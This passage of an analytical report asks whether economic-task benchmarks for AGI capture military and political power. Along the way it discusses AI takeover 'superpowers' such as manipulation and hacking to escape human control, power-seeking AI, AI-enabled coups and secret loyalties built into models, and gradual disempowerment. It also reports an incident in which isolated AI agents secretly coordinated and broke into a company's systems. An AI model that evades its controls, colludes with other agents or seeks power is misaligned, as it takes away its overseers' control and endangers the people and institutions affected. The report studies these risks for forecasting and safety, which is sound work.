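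The change can also be abrupt. In a version where people can earn more outside these firms, the number of coders and writers falls gradually as the AI's task skills improve. But when its coordination score passes about 0.85, firms made up only of AI agents undercut the human ones, and all 12 coders and writers lose their jobs at once, with no warning in the task scores.

Some evidence suggests that current AI is weak at coordination. Imas and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which systems of several agents failed at 41% to 87% of tasks, depending on the test. The research also found that adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39% to 70% worse. Newer models may well do better.

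Imas and colleagues also cite an incident from July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a security test set up a secret message board. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues rightly treat this as a failure of control, but it also suggests that AI agents can already coordinate on a large scale in some circumstances.

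*The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) reports something similar from companies that have adopted AI aggressively. Teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, but this has mostly caused infighting and confusion about how to coordinate everyone else. Mollick calls AI a "single-player technology". If he is right, AI can score highly on individual assignments while the wider economy changes only modestly.

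Imas and colleagues do not present the model as a forecast, and they admit that the formula behind these numbers is somewhat ad hoc. The sharp threshold at 1 comes from that formula, and nobody knows where a real AI system would fall on the scale. The model also covers only competition in which firms win by producing more cheaply. They cannot jail a rival's managers, bribe its regulator or sabotage its factory.

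## Which tasks confer power, and do paid-work tests include them?

Jailing a rival or sabotaging its factory can defeat an opponent without producing anything more cheaply. Writers who worry about AI and power have tried to list the skills behind this kind of success. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up one of the best-known lists in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he named six "superpowers" that would help an AI system take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the chapter, summarises what each would be for:

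- intelligence amplification, for making itself more intelligent
- strategising, for reaching distant goals despite opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- hacking, for stealing money and hardware, and also for escaping control
- technology research, for developing weapons, surveillance and space transport
- economic productivity, for earning money to fund the takeover

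Of Bostrom's six superpowers, only economic productivity resembles the measure in OpenAI's charter, and he includes it because of what the money could buy. One superpower can also help a system gain another or substitute for it. A system that was excellent at AI research could use it to improve its own social skills, and one that was good at hacking could steal money it couldn't earn. A weighted sum doesn't capture this well, because a second way to reach the same goal adds little once a system has the first. The superpowers are also relative to other agents nearby, so a system could lose one when its rivals improved, without getting any worse.

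In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) turned a similar list into a definition. A system has "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world when done very well. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion or manipulation, and business, military and political strategy.

Unlike the charter's definition, this one requires a system to beat the best humans, but only on some powerful tasks rather than on most paid ones. Carlsmith says a system could qualify without being AGI or "human-level". To be dangerous in the way that concerns him, it must also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help those plans. A system that only writes a good business plan on request is not a planner in his sense, though it might get full marks on a test like GDPval.

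Carlsmith admits that his standard is imprecise and says he would favour a more exact threshold, at which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. Although he is writing about power, this more precise threshold is an economic one. He doesn't think AI has to reach it to be dangerous.

### Thresholds based on harm

AI developers keep their own lists to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its purpose is to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the "high" level in biology if, for example, it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It reaches that level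 in AI self-improvement if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

These thresholds differ from a weighted average because crossing any one of them is enough to require safeguards. In the invented example of systems A and B, B scored 0.95 at network intrusion but did badly at office work. Under a cyber threshold of 0.9, B would need safeguards whatever it scored elsewhere. System A scored 0.1 at intrusion and would need none, even though it scored far higher than B under market weights.

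The harm a model could cause is different from the power it confers. A model that helps novices produce a known pathogen makes weak actors more dangerous but offers little to a state that already has weapons laboratories. A model that helped a governing party take control of a country's courts and election commission might cross none of OpenAI's thresholds, because the party could do this without killing anyone or causing much immediate economic damage.

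Developers disagree about whether to track persuasion. OpenAI tracked it in its first framework, from December 2023, but dropped it as a category in the 2025 version and left it mainly to usage rules. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Neither company's 2025 framework had a threshold for commanding troops, analysing intelligence, building coalitions or holding office.

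### Military channels

RAND, an American research organisation that often advises the US government on defence, has examined the military side more closely. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, RAND's Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI might produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not strike back in kind. AGI might also teach non-experts to make dangerous weapons, become an independent actor that people could not control, or set off a destabilising race between countries.

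His remaining problem is a slower change in what makes armies effective. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, and his co-authors divide this into four contests:

- quantity against quality
- hiding against finding
- centralised against decentralised command
- cyber offence against cyber defence

The same AI ability can strengthen one country and weaken another. AI that made submarines easy to find would hurt whichever navy relied most on hiding them. Burdette and his co-authors conclude that the US military should look for uses of AI that rely on large numbers, deception, cyber resilience and mission command, in which senior officers set the aim and let their juniors decide how to achieve it. RAND's *Strategic competition in the age of AI* adds AI's effects on escalation towards war and the stability of nuclear deterrence.

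In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, RAND researchers Mitre and Predd distinguish military abilities from economic ones. They write about AI that could match people in nearly all "economically and militarily significant domains". OpenAI's charter defines AGI only by economically valuable work.

### Eight strategic tasks

The next table combines these lists and adds seizing or holding political office, which none of them includes directly. For each task, it shows whether people do it for pay, whether official US wage data cover it, and whether any test measures it.

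| Strategic task | Paid occupation? | Official wage data? | In GDPval or the RLI? | Other kinds of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military command and planning | Yes, in the armed forces | No | No | War games and simulations |
| Network intrusion | Yes, with permission or for a government | No separate figure | No | Hacking contests, simulated networks |
| Intelligence analysis | Yes | Only within a wider group of detectives | Not directly; private detectives are closest | Forecasting contests test part of it |
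| Weapons research | Yes | By profession, not by whether the work is on weapons | Not directly; mechanical engineers are closest | Tests of biological and chemical knowledge |
| Mass persuasion | Often, but volunteers also do it | For paid jobs such as public relations | Partly, through journalism, video and advertising | Experiments on changing people's opinions |
| Coalition building and bargaining | Usually part of another job | Only within broader jobs | No | Negotiation games such as *Diplomacy* |
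| Seizing or holding office | Holding it usually is; seizing it is a crime | State and local legislators, but not Congress | No | No standard test |
| AI research | Yes | Yes, mixed with other computer research | Not directly; software developers are closest | Tests of machine-learning engineering |

The reasons for the gaps vary. Military work is missing from the wage data (see the section on market weights), but that does not explain why AI research is missing from the RLI. Mazeika and colleagues did not exclude Upwork's "AI & Machine Learning" or "Information Security & Compliance" categories when they started collecting projects, but neither is among the 23 categories in the final test. They did exclude public law, project management, and marketing and public relations strategy from the start.

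Most of these skills are testable, as the last column shows, and results from cyber, persuasion and crisis tests appear later in this report. But each test uses its own scale, and there is no agreed way to combine the scores into a single number like GDPval's for office work. The tests also vary in how closely they resemble the real task. A game of *Diplomacy* includes promises and betrayals, for example, but its losses don't carry over to the next game.

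### What the paid-work tests do sample

The omission looks much smaller if we compare skills instead of job titles. Writing, planning and programming are useful in most strategic tasks, and GDPval tests a good deal of all three. Mitre began his testimony by asking what the US government would do if a company's next model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1%. That ability would also be very valuable in the market for software developers, whose total wages are the highest of any occupation in GDPval's professional and technical sector.

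Military logistics is also close to civilian work. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from 16 journals linked to China's armed forces. The Chinese writers want AI to speed up "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and to improve supply, transport and maintenance. GDPval includes shipping and inventory clerks and purchasing agents, whose civilian jobs involve many of the same problems. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues warn that journal articles may not match what the army actually does, but any army needs to track its supplies and spare parts.

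GDPval gives persuasion more weight than payroll would justify, because it counts the small information sector, which includes journalists, editors and producers, as much as sectors with far larger payrolls. Patwardhan and colleagues also kept some tasks with political content because such themes come up in the occupations they tested. The 44 occupations do not include public relations managers or fundraising managers, whose jobs are closer to running a political campaign.

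One of the RLI projects that the agent Manus completed was a pair of Halloween-themed Facebook adverts for a sale. A political party that wanted adverts before an election would need similar skills. Mazeika and colleagues left content writing out of the RLI partly because AI could already do many writing projects, so a low RLI score is weak evidence about whether a system can write propaganda.

Newer tests are filling some of the gaps. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces GDPWorks, a set of 83 tasks that adds 36 occupations to GDPval's 44. The new occupations include bioinformatics scientists, whose knowledge overlaps with research on biological weapons and on defences against them. The tasks are also harder in some ways, with a median of six reference files per task, compared with one in GDPval.

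A GDPval score is therefore some evidence about strategic ability, but it is better for ruling that ability out than for establishing it. A system that can't write a coherent procurement plan probably can't plan an invasion coherently either, but it might still do very badly against an enemy general even if its procurement plans were excellent.

### What changes when someone is trying to stop you

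Suppose two commanders each divide nine battalions among three mountain passes. Whoever sends more battalions to a pass takes it, and whoever takes two passes wins. An even split of (3, 3, 3) loses to (4, 5, 0). That plan loses to (0, 7, 2), which loses to the even split.

None of these plans is best, because how well each one works depends on what the other commander does. An expert who saw only one of them could not say how good it was. GDPval and the RLI compare the AI's work with a professional's, which makes sense for a spreadsheet, because its totals are right or wrong whatever other accountants are doing. A battle plan has no such totals to check. To grade a commander, a tester needs opponents, and the grade will depend on which ones the tester chooses.

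Intelligence analysts also face opponents who lie, so they have to ask which of their documents the other side wanted them to find. In GDPval, by contrast, experts supply up to 38 reference files with a task so that the AI has what it needs. Warren, Menthe and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence*, worry that US Air Force analysts could lose their skill at making sense of information if they rely on AI. They suggest datasets that would train analysts to recognise useful data in realistic conditions. Recognising it will get harder if armies follow Burdette's advice and invest more in deception.

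Secrecy also makes intrusion and planning hard to test. A public test cannot include a country's real war plans, and a government with an unusually good way into its rival's networks has strong reasons not to reveal it. The best available tests may therefore use conditions quite unlike the real ones.

Power also depends on authority and credibility, which are not skills and which paid-work tests leave out. A general's order moves troops because the law and the chain of command require them to obey. An AI system could write an identical order, but nothing would happen unless someone with authority signed it. In bargaining, one side's offer to withdraw from a town is worth something only if the other side expects the promise to hold. That expectation depends on past conduct, outside guarantees and what the side making the offer would lose by breaking the promise, none of which a grader can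 find in the text of the offer.

O\*NET's scales also handle very rare events poorly. On the frequency scale, a decision that a president faces once in thirty years would get the same rating as an annual stock check. The importance scale stops at 5, so avoiding a nuclear war could be rated at most five times as important as the least important task.

Even a tester who gave such decisions enormous weight would struggle to measure reliability. After n trials without a failure, the highest failure rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is

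1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Mazeika and colleagues used this kind of bound for a different purpose. They re-examined 50 randomly chosen projects, found no case where a judge had wrongly rejected the AI's work, and concluded that such errors occurred at most 5.8% of the time. Fifty nuclear crises without a disaster would give the same bound, but a 5.8% chance of disaster in each crisis would be far too high. Showing that the rate was below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 crises without a disaster.

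Simulations can generate enough data, but not necessarily realistic data. Zhang, Xu and colleagues explored AI-assisted planning of air missions in *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (2020). They call simulations crucial where data are scarce, but say that developers have to balance speed against accuracy, which determines how well the results carry over to the real world. The Chinese military writers also list scarce data among their main obstacles, along with commanders who don't understand AI well enough.

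### Capability and power

A test could in principle include opponents, deception and rare crises, but it is harder to see how it could include the position a person holds. Lyndon Johnson gained power when he became president on 22 November 1963, though he was no better at strategy or persuasion than he had been that morning.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that talk of "superintelligence" confuses capability, which is what a system can do, with power, which is the ability to change one's environment. On their account, people became powerful mainly by using tools, not through raw intelligence. A more capable AI system does not automatically become more powerful, because people decide what it may do and access, and can monitor it, audit its work and build in ways to shut it down.

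Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that advanced AI would not make human labour superfluous (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They expect people to spend a growing share of their working time controlling AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which later restated their thesis, describes a "long causal chain" between better AI and its effects on society. Benefits and risks arise when people use a system, not when it scores well on a test.

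If they are right, no list of tasks can fully capture power. The same model adds far more to the power of a government that controls police and armies than to that of a student with a laptop. Power weights would then have to describe the system together with its user. Mitre similarly reads military history as showing that being able to adopt a new technology has mattered more than being the first to invent it.

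Carlsmith had answered a version of this argument in 2021. He agreed that the most powerful human actors are groups with technology, such as countries and companies, and that an unaided, uneducated human might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. He also thought the popular comparison between humans and chimpanzees was weak, because chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

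He replies that AI agents can form groups and use technology too. He thinks the ability to create and use technology better than people do is one of the main things that would make advanced AI formidable. An actor can also acquire position through skill. Politicians win office partly by persuading voters, and a system extremely good at strategy and persuasion might get people to give it the access it lacked. Competition could have the same effect without any manipulation, if a general who insisted on approving every decision kept losing to one who did not.

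This reply weakens the distinction but does not remove it. A skilled newcomer can rise, but this usually takes time, and those in charge can often notice and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is most convincing for a system with narrow permissions and watchful supervisors. It is less reassuring when the supervisors want the power, because they already hold the position and the AI can supply the skill.

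Mike Loukides, writing for the technology publisher O'Reilly, is broadly sympathetic to the essay but thinks scale deserves more attention. AI can do things in greater volume and at greater speed than anyone could before, which is another source of power that task scores leave out. A score measures the quality of one piece of work, not the number of copies of the AI running. A million copies of a mediocre AI propagandist, each talking to a different voter, might threaten a government even though one copy would not.

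### Why nobody can look up the power weights

Some strategic tasks do have prices. Brokers buy and sell undisclosed flaws in software, and consultants charge for advice on winning elections. But a software flaw is useless against an opponent who runs different software, and it loses most of its value once the maker fixes it. Betting markets put a price on a party's chance of winning, but not on how much each speech or advert contributed to it.

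To work out power weights, someone would have to know how much an actor's chance of prevailing rises when it gets slightly better at a task. A small invented contest shows what that involves. Suppose an actor can win either by breaking into the opponent's networks or by persuading the opponent's supporters to change sides. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one works is

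P = 1 − (1 − ae)(1 − bf)

Here a is the actor's skill at intrusion and b is its skill at persuasion, both between 0 and 1. The opponent's exposure to intrusion is e, and its exposure to persuasion is f. A slight improvement in intrusion raises P at the rate e(1 − bf), and one in persuasion raises it at the rate f(1 − ae). Dividing each rate by the sum of the two gives the power weights. The next table keeps both skills at 0.5.

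| Opponent | Exposure to intrusion | Exposure to persuasion | Chance of prevailing | Weight of intrusion | Weight of persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship with a networked army | 0.8 | 0.1 | 43.0% | 93% | 7% |
| Popular movement with few computers | 0.1 | 0.6 | 33.5% | 11% | 89% |
| The same dictatorship after securing its networks | 0.2 | 0.1 | 14.5% | 68% | 32% |

The actor has the same skills in every row, but intrusion has almost all the weight against the dictatorship and very little against the popular movement. When the dictatorship secures its networks, the actor's chance of winning falls by two-thirds and the weights shift again, so a test built on last year's weights would be out of date.

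The weights also depend on the actor's other skills. If its skill at intrusion rose from 0.5 to 1 before the dictatorship secured its networks, the weight of persuasion would fall from 7% to under 3%, because the actor would seldom need it. Market weights also change over time, but on any given date everyone can use the same payroll figures, while two countries with different enemies would need different power weights.

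Real contests have many more than two ways to win, and opponents deliberately choose their exposure and react to what they believe. Mitre warned that nations' perceptions of AGI could become as critical as the technology itself. A government that wrongly believed its rival had a decisive cyberweapon might back down or attack first, and either way that belief would matter more than anyone's test score.

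People who agree about today's facts could still weight AI research very differently. The journalist Derek Thompson describes a group of technologists, philosophers and writers who expect AI that writes its own code to set off a cycle of self-improvement. If they are right, AI research deserves a very large weight, because success at it would soon bring success at everything else. The weight should be much smaller if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that better models would still have to go through the same slow adoption process.

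Carlsmith allowed for this uncertainty by tying his definition to "today's world", writing that the tasks that confer power can change dramatically as society and technology change. In remarks accompanying his testimony, Mitre urged the government to give military operators AI and let them experiment, to look for possible routes to a wonder weapon. In effect, he was proposing to find out by trial which tasks confer power.

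## Does economic output turn into military and political power anyway?

Defenders of market weights have a good answer to the complaint that paid-work tests leave out war and politics: whoever can do most paid work can buy or build the rest. An AI system that outperformed people at engineering, programming and management would make its owner rich, and the owner could spend the money on weapons, spies and election campaigns. For much the same reason, Bostrom counted economic productivity among the superpowers an AI might have.

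This answer assumes that the ability to do paid work will raise output, which depends on how widely people use the system. It also assumes that the extra output will give its owner an advantage over rivals. If two hostile countries buy the same AI and both double their output, neither gains an advantage. Historians have plenty of evidence on whether output leads to power, because they can compare what each side in a war produced with who won.

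### What the richer side wins

The best evidence for the defence comes from the two world wars. Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, finds that the Allied great powers had 2.4 times the GDP of the Axis great powers before the war, 2.0 times in 1941 and 3.3 times in 1944, using the alliances of 1942 throughout. Harrison (2004), in *Why the Rich Won*, counts 370,000 combat aircraft built by the Allies against 144,000 by the Axis, and 216,000 armoured vehicles against 51,000.

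Harrison found that a country's plans and preparations had little visible effect on the resources it supplied to the front. Its size and prosperity before the war mattered most. British and American troops who met Axis forces on equal terms often lost, but their side could make mistakes without losing the war. The Allies survived the failed Gallipoli landings of 1915, while the Axis could not recover from Stalingrad.

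But output took time to matter. Until late 1941 or early 1942, surprise, speed and skilful generalship brought Germany and Japan repeated victories over opponents with more resources. France fell in six weeks in 1940. Harrison thinks economic factors began to affect the outcome only when the attackers' plans for a quick victory failed, at the Marne in 1914 and outside Moscow in 1941.

### Measuring a country's power

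Political scientists who want one number for a country's power often use GDP or the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). CINC averages a country's share of the world total in six categories: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military spending and military personnel. It is a weighted sum like the ones used to define AGI, with each category weighted one-sixth.

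GDP and CINC can give very different estimates of countries' relative power. In 2007, CINC ranked China well above the United States, although China's GDP was only about a quarter of America's at market exchange rates. *Deficiency of Disparity*, an article on the Marine Corps University's website, describes the problem this creates for power transition theory, which links great-power war to a challenger catching up with the leading state. The theory sets the threshold for such a war at 80% of the leader's power, and a challenger can be above it by CINC but below it by GDP.

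The political scientist Michael Beckley thinks both measures overstate the power of large, poor countries. In *The Power of Nations*, he proposes counting net resources, meaning what a country has left after meeting its costs. Suppose two countries each produce $1 trillion a year, one with 20 million people and the other with 200 million. If meeting each person's basic needs costs $3,000 a year, the first country has $940 billion left and the second only $400 billion.

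Net resources are hard to measure directly, so Beckley uses GDP multiplied by GDP per head as a substitute. He tested it on wars and disputes from the past two centuries, and it predicted the winner more often than GDP or CINC did. The formula is crude, since it would rate the first country in the example ten times as powerful as the second, although the first has only 2.35 times as much to spare.

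The next table applies the formula to Harrison's figures. Each number is the first side's total divided by the second's, so a number above 1 favours the first side.

| Comparison | Population | GDP | GDP × GDP per head | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China and the Japanese empire, 1938 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 | Japan occupied much of China but could not finish the war |
| Soviet Union and Germany, 1938 | More than 2 | About 1 | 0.4 | The Soviet Union won, with allies |
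| Main Allies and Central Powers, 1914 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | Four years of near stalemate |
| The same, after the US replaced Russia | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.2 | The Allies won |

Beckley's formula accounts for China better than GDP does, because China had the larger economy but was much poorer per head. It works badly for the Soviet Union, which it rates at less than half of Germany's strength. Harrison treats the Soviet Union as an exception because Stalin's command economy could produce far more military power than its income would predict. The way a country organises its economy can therefore make up for much of the military disadvantage of being poor.

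### Skill, and wars the richer side lost

The military analyst Stephen Biddle thinks measures of this kind miss something more basic, which is force employment, or how an army uses what it has. In his 2004 book *Military Power*, he wrote that the standard measures of capability predicted military outcomes no better than coin flips, which he explains by their neglect of force employment. According to a 2005 review, he gives it as big a role as the size of the forces and the sophistication of their technology.

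Biddle argues that since about 1900 firepower has been so deadly that troops who move in the open in large groups die. Armies survive by using cover, spreading out, firing to keep the enemy's heads down and letting small units move independently, while commanders hold reserves and defend in depth. He calls this the modern system. It is hard to learn, and some governments do not want the independent junior officers it requires. An army that can't use it loses its soldiers before its size can give it an advantage.

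Forecasts of the 1991 Gulf War show how wrong analysts can be when they neglect skill. According to Biddle, even the closest prewar estimate of American losses was more than twice the actual figure, and most were more than ten times too high. The analysts knew how many tanks Iraq had but overestimated how well its army could use them.

The richer side has also lost some wars. Japan beat Russia in 1905 even though Russia's economy was much larger, and the United States failed to keep its allies in power in South Vietnam and Afghanistan. Fighting skill was only part of the reason. The United States could have spent far more on either war, but its opponents cared more about the result and were willing to wait.

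Beckley answered part of this argument in an earlier paper, *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, which examines claims that democracy, Western culture, education and good relations between soldiers and civilians make armies more effective. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reports that once he held GDP per head constant, these factors no longer explained differences in military power, and democracy even seemed to make countries weaker. He considers Vietnam an exception.

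If Beckley is right, rich countries tend to fight well because the things that make them productive, such as schools and competent administrators, also make good armies. GDP per head would then measure some of the skill Biddle has in mind, so Beckley and Biddle disagree less than they seem to.

That supports market weights less than it seems to, because income from AI might not come with better schools or officials. It could be more like income from oil, which a country can earn without becoming good at much else. Kuwait was much richer per head than Iraq in 1990, and Iraq overran it in about two days. Under Beckley's formula, if AI doubled a country's output without changing its population, the country's power would quadruple. This could be badly wrong if the country's army and ministries stayed as they were.

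### What the conversion requires

Turning output into military strength takes time, because factories have to switch from cars to tanks and recruits have to learn to fight. The following invented war shows how much the delay matters. The attacker starts with A units of military strength and adds a units a year. The richer defender starts with B units and adds b units a year, but only after a delay of d years. If we ignore losses in battle, the defender catches up after

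T = d + (A − B + ad) / (b − a)

years. Suppose the attacker starts with 150 units and adds 30 a year, while the defender starts with 100 and adds 90 a year after a one-year delay. Then T is 1 + 80/60, or two years and four months. If the attacker can win before then, the defender's larger economy will not save it.

| Change to the defender | Time to catch up |
|---|---|
| None | 28 months |
| Military output doubles | 18 months |
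| The delay disappears | 10 months |

In this example, removing the delay helps more than doubling output. An AI system that was good at most paid work would presumably raise output, but it would shorten the delay only if it also helped redesign factories, train crews and get contracts signed. Armies that keep large stocks of weapons or have factories ready to switch to making weapons face a shorter delay even without AI.

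To turn economic output into power, a government also has to be able to get hold of it. Before the First World War, Britain's colonies, excluding the self-governing Dominions, had about eight times Britain's population and a similar total income. Britain could use little of that income against Germany because, as Harrison explains, most of it was far from the fighting, hard to tax and already needed to keep the colonies' people alive.

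A company with enormous profits can hire lobbyists and guards, but it cannot conscript soldiers or legally buy bombers. The state where it operates can tax it, regulate it or take it over. An AI company's profits might therefore add more to its government's power than to its own, if the government noticed in time and was willing to act.

### Could AI shift power before it raises growth?

A dispute about how to forecast advanced AI centers on the delay between a technology's invention and its effect on output. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that forecasters should care most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He thought this point could easily come years before world economic growth sped up.

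Kokotajlo was replying partly to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who defined a slow takeoff, or transition to very powerful AI, in terms of economic growth. As Kokotajlo gives the definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, several times the normal rate, so everyone would have a very obvious warning.

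Kokotajlo argues that GDP growth may speed up too late to warn of a point of no return. Some AI abilities speed up growth once people have put them to wide use, while a different set leads to the point of no return, perhaps after a much shorter delay. If the growth-raising abilities arrive in year 0 but take five years to show up in GDP, and the dangerous ones arrive in year 2 and take one year, the point of no return comes two years before growth speeds up. GDP would be a good warning only if both the abilities and the delays matched closely, and he saw no reason to expect that.

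He suggested several reasons why the dangerous abilities might act sooner:

- An AI that cost $1 million a day to run would be too expensive to replace most workers, but a political faction could afford it as a strategist.
- Speeding up the world economy takes new products, tests and factories, while a political or military takeover might take less time.
- A dangerous AI might only have to persuade people in power to keep ignoring those who warned about it.
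- Rival governments might keep their best AI secret instead of selling it.
- AI research might move so fast that much more dangerous systems arrive before companies have finished installing the earlier ones.

He also pointed out that dozens of actors could already cause a global catastrophe, while none could noticeably speed up world growth. When a reader objected that those actors were also trying to make the world richer, he said he meant growth of about 9% a year or more.

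Kokotajlo's main historical example is European conquest. Hernán Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico. By 1700, European states directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. But growth in world output did not speed up much until around 1850. Kokotajlo thinks other societies had passed a point of no return by 1700, after which they could do little to prevent European dominance.

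According to Kokotajlo, Christiano objected to this historical precedent because growth in parts of Europe was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Population is a reasonable guide to output before industrialisation, so an observer watching Britain rather than the whole world might have noticed the change. Kokotajlo accepted that the output of the leading countries was a better measure than world output, and that his example was weaker than he had thought.

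This objection fits Britain better than Spain, though. Spain's population growth rose only from 0.11% to 0.13% a year over the same periods, so anyone watching it would have had almost no warning that Spain would conquer Mexico and Peru.

In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett added an argument on Kokotajlo's side. He quoted a textbook in which the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt explain that technologies such as the steam engine and the computer require costly restructuring, and may even reduce output and employment at first. If AI follows the same pattern, growth could be slowest just as the technology becomes important.

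In a later review of his own essay, Kokotajlo reports that Christiano was not convinced and still expected growth to speed up first. Christiano thought companies would develop AI products much faster than they had developed earlier products, so they could deploy each generation widely before a substantially better one appeared.

Regulation could also prevent very powerful AI tools from producing much extra growth. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, a short post written after ChatGPT's release, considers the possibility that governments will keep AI out of areas such as housing and medicine. It proposes a new term for having powerful AI without much extra growth. A commenter suggested looking for other measures instead, such as ones that would have shown computers replacing typists.

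Neither side has been proved right yet, since world growth has stayed at around 3% a year, apart from the pandemic slump and recovery, and there has been no obvious point of no return. But growth has been a poor guide to progress in AI. By 2020, some people had told Kokotajlo that anyone who gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2032 should give close to a 50% chance to 8% world growth by 2025. Growth in 2025 was far below 8%, yet within a year the share of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects that AI agents completed rose from 2.5% to 15.8%.

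The speed of new releases also counts against Christiano's reply. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by mid-November Epoch AI was publishing results for GPT-6.2 Astra. Eleven weeks is too short for most companies to reorganise around a new model. Several generations together could still raise growth well before any of them threatens a government. Companies adopt AI faster than factories adopted electric motors, because they don't need to rebuild anything to start using it.

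### Workers, soldiers and officials

Paid work affects power through economic output, but also because rulers depend on the people who do the work, and those people can refuse. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist official, as head of the government. Trade unions called a general strike that stopped transport and cut off electricity, and many civil servants refused to follow Kapp's orders. He gave up after four days.

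Most of the people who stopped him did ordinary jobs. If machines had run the power stations and ministries, he could have ignored the strike, even if those machines were useless in battle. Automating ordinary work can therefore shift power towards rulers without any AI system mastering a strategic task. Market weights reflect how much paid work people do, so they capture some of this, but unevenly, because a few thousand power station workers can shut down a country while earning a tiny share of its wages.

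Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) generalize this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, claiming that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to take part. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, leaders have less reason to care what everyone else wants. This can happen without any AI system rebelling, because companies and countries that keep people in charge may lose to competitors that don't.

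Changes in one area can also make the others worse. A government that gets most of its tax from a few AI companies has more reason to listen to them than to voters. Those companies can then lobby for laws that let them replace more people, which makes the government even more dependent on the companies.

This argument has reasonable replies. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in most democracies treat them well because they vote. Norway earns a lot from oil and remains a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a state depends less on its workers' taxes. People might also own shares in AI companies, or have AI advisers that warn them when they are losing influence.

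These replies are stronger for the first decades of automation than for the long run. Pensioners' votes count because officials and courts enforce election results, and most of those officials are people with families who also vote. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and many other oil exporters never became democratic. A good adviser can tell citizens that their influence is shrinking, but citizens may still be unable to stop the loss if every country fears falling behind.

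A process like this would probably show up in economic statistics because it works by replacing workers. Wages would make up a shrinking share of income, and governments would collect more of their revenue from companies. Market weights are a much better warning of this slow change than of the sudden loss of control that Kokotajlo worries about.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers a faster route to power. People who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, and the paper argues that AI could remove this need. It describes three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that appear to serve the public. A small group could also have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at tasks such as cyberattacks, weapons development and political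 strategy.

The fewer people a coup needs, the less likely it is that one of them will refuse to take part. Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, each has a 2% chance of refusing, and a single refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If AI makes it possible with only ten officers, the chance rises to about 82%. Real officers watch one another and may all change sides together, so these figures are only illustrative.

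Copies of one AI model are likely to make the same choice, so if one obeys an unlawful order, the rest probably will too. But if developers successfully train the model to refuse such orders, every copy will refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against AI helping with coups, checks for secret loyalties in AI models, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems. These safeguards depend on people adopting them before a leader has reason to block them.

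Another reply is that AI systems without bodies cannot occupy a parliament or guard a prison. As long as soldiers and police do this work, they can refuse, as some Soviet troops did during the failed coup of August 1991. This protection will weaken if armies buy large numbers of robots and drones, and a leader who already holds office may not need much force.

Paid-work scores would be a poor warning of such a coup. The armed forces earn only about 1% of American pay, so an AI could replace every soldier and barely change a score that weights jobs by pay. Automating office work would raise the score far more, even if the army still obeyed the courts.

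### Long contests and short ones

Market weights are a fair proxy for power in a long contest between states that can tax and direct their economies. The Second World War after 1942 is the clearest case. A long rivalry without fighting could be another, since each side has years to turn new wealth into weapons, research and alliances. The proxy works best when rivals cannot get equally good AI and when the abilities that raise output also improve the army and the civil service.

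This reasoning applies much less well to surprise attacks and small groups. A cyberattack that disabled a country's power grid and communications might be over before its factories could respond. The attack could also reduce the richer side's output, which makes the catch-up formula above too optimistic for that side. Small actors may need only one expensive ability. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make much richer countries reluctant to attack it.

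AI could make economic output matter more or less in war. If it lets factories switch to making weapons in weeks, output will matter sooner, and weighting work by its market value will be a better guide to military power. If it speeds up attacks more than mobilisation, more wars will end before output matters.

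## Have economic and strategic abilities risen together in recent models?

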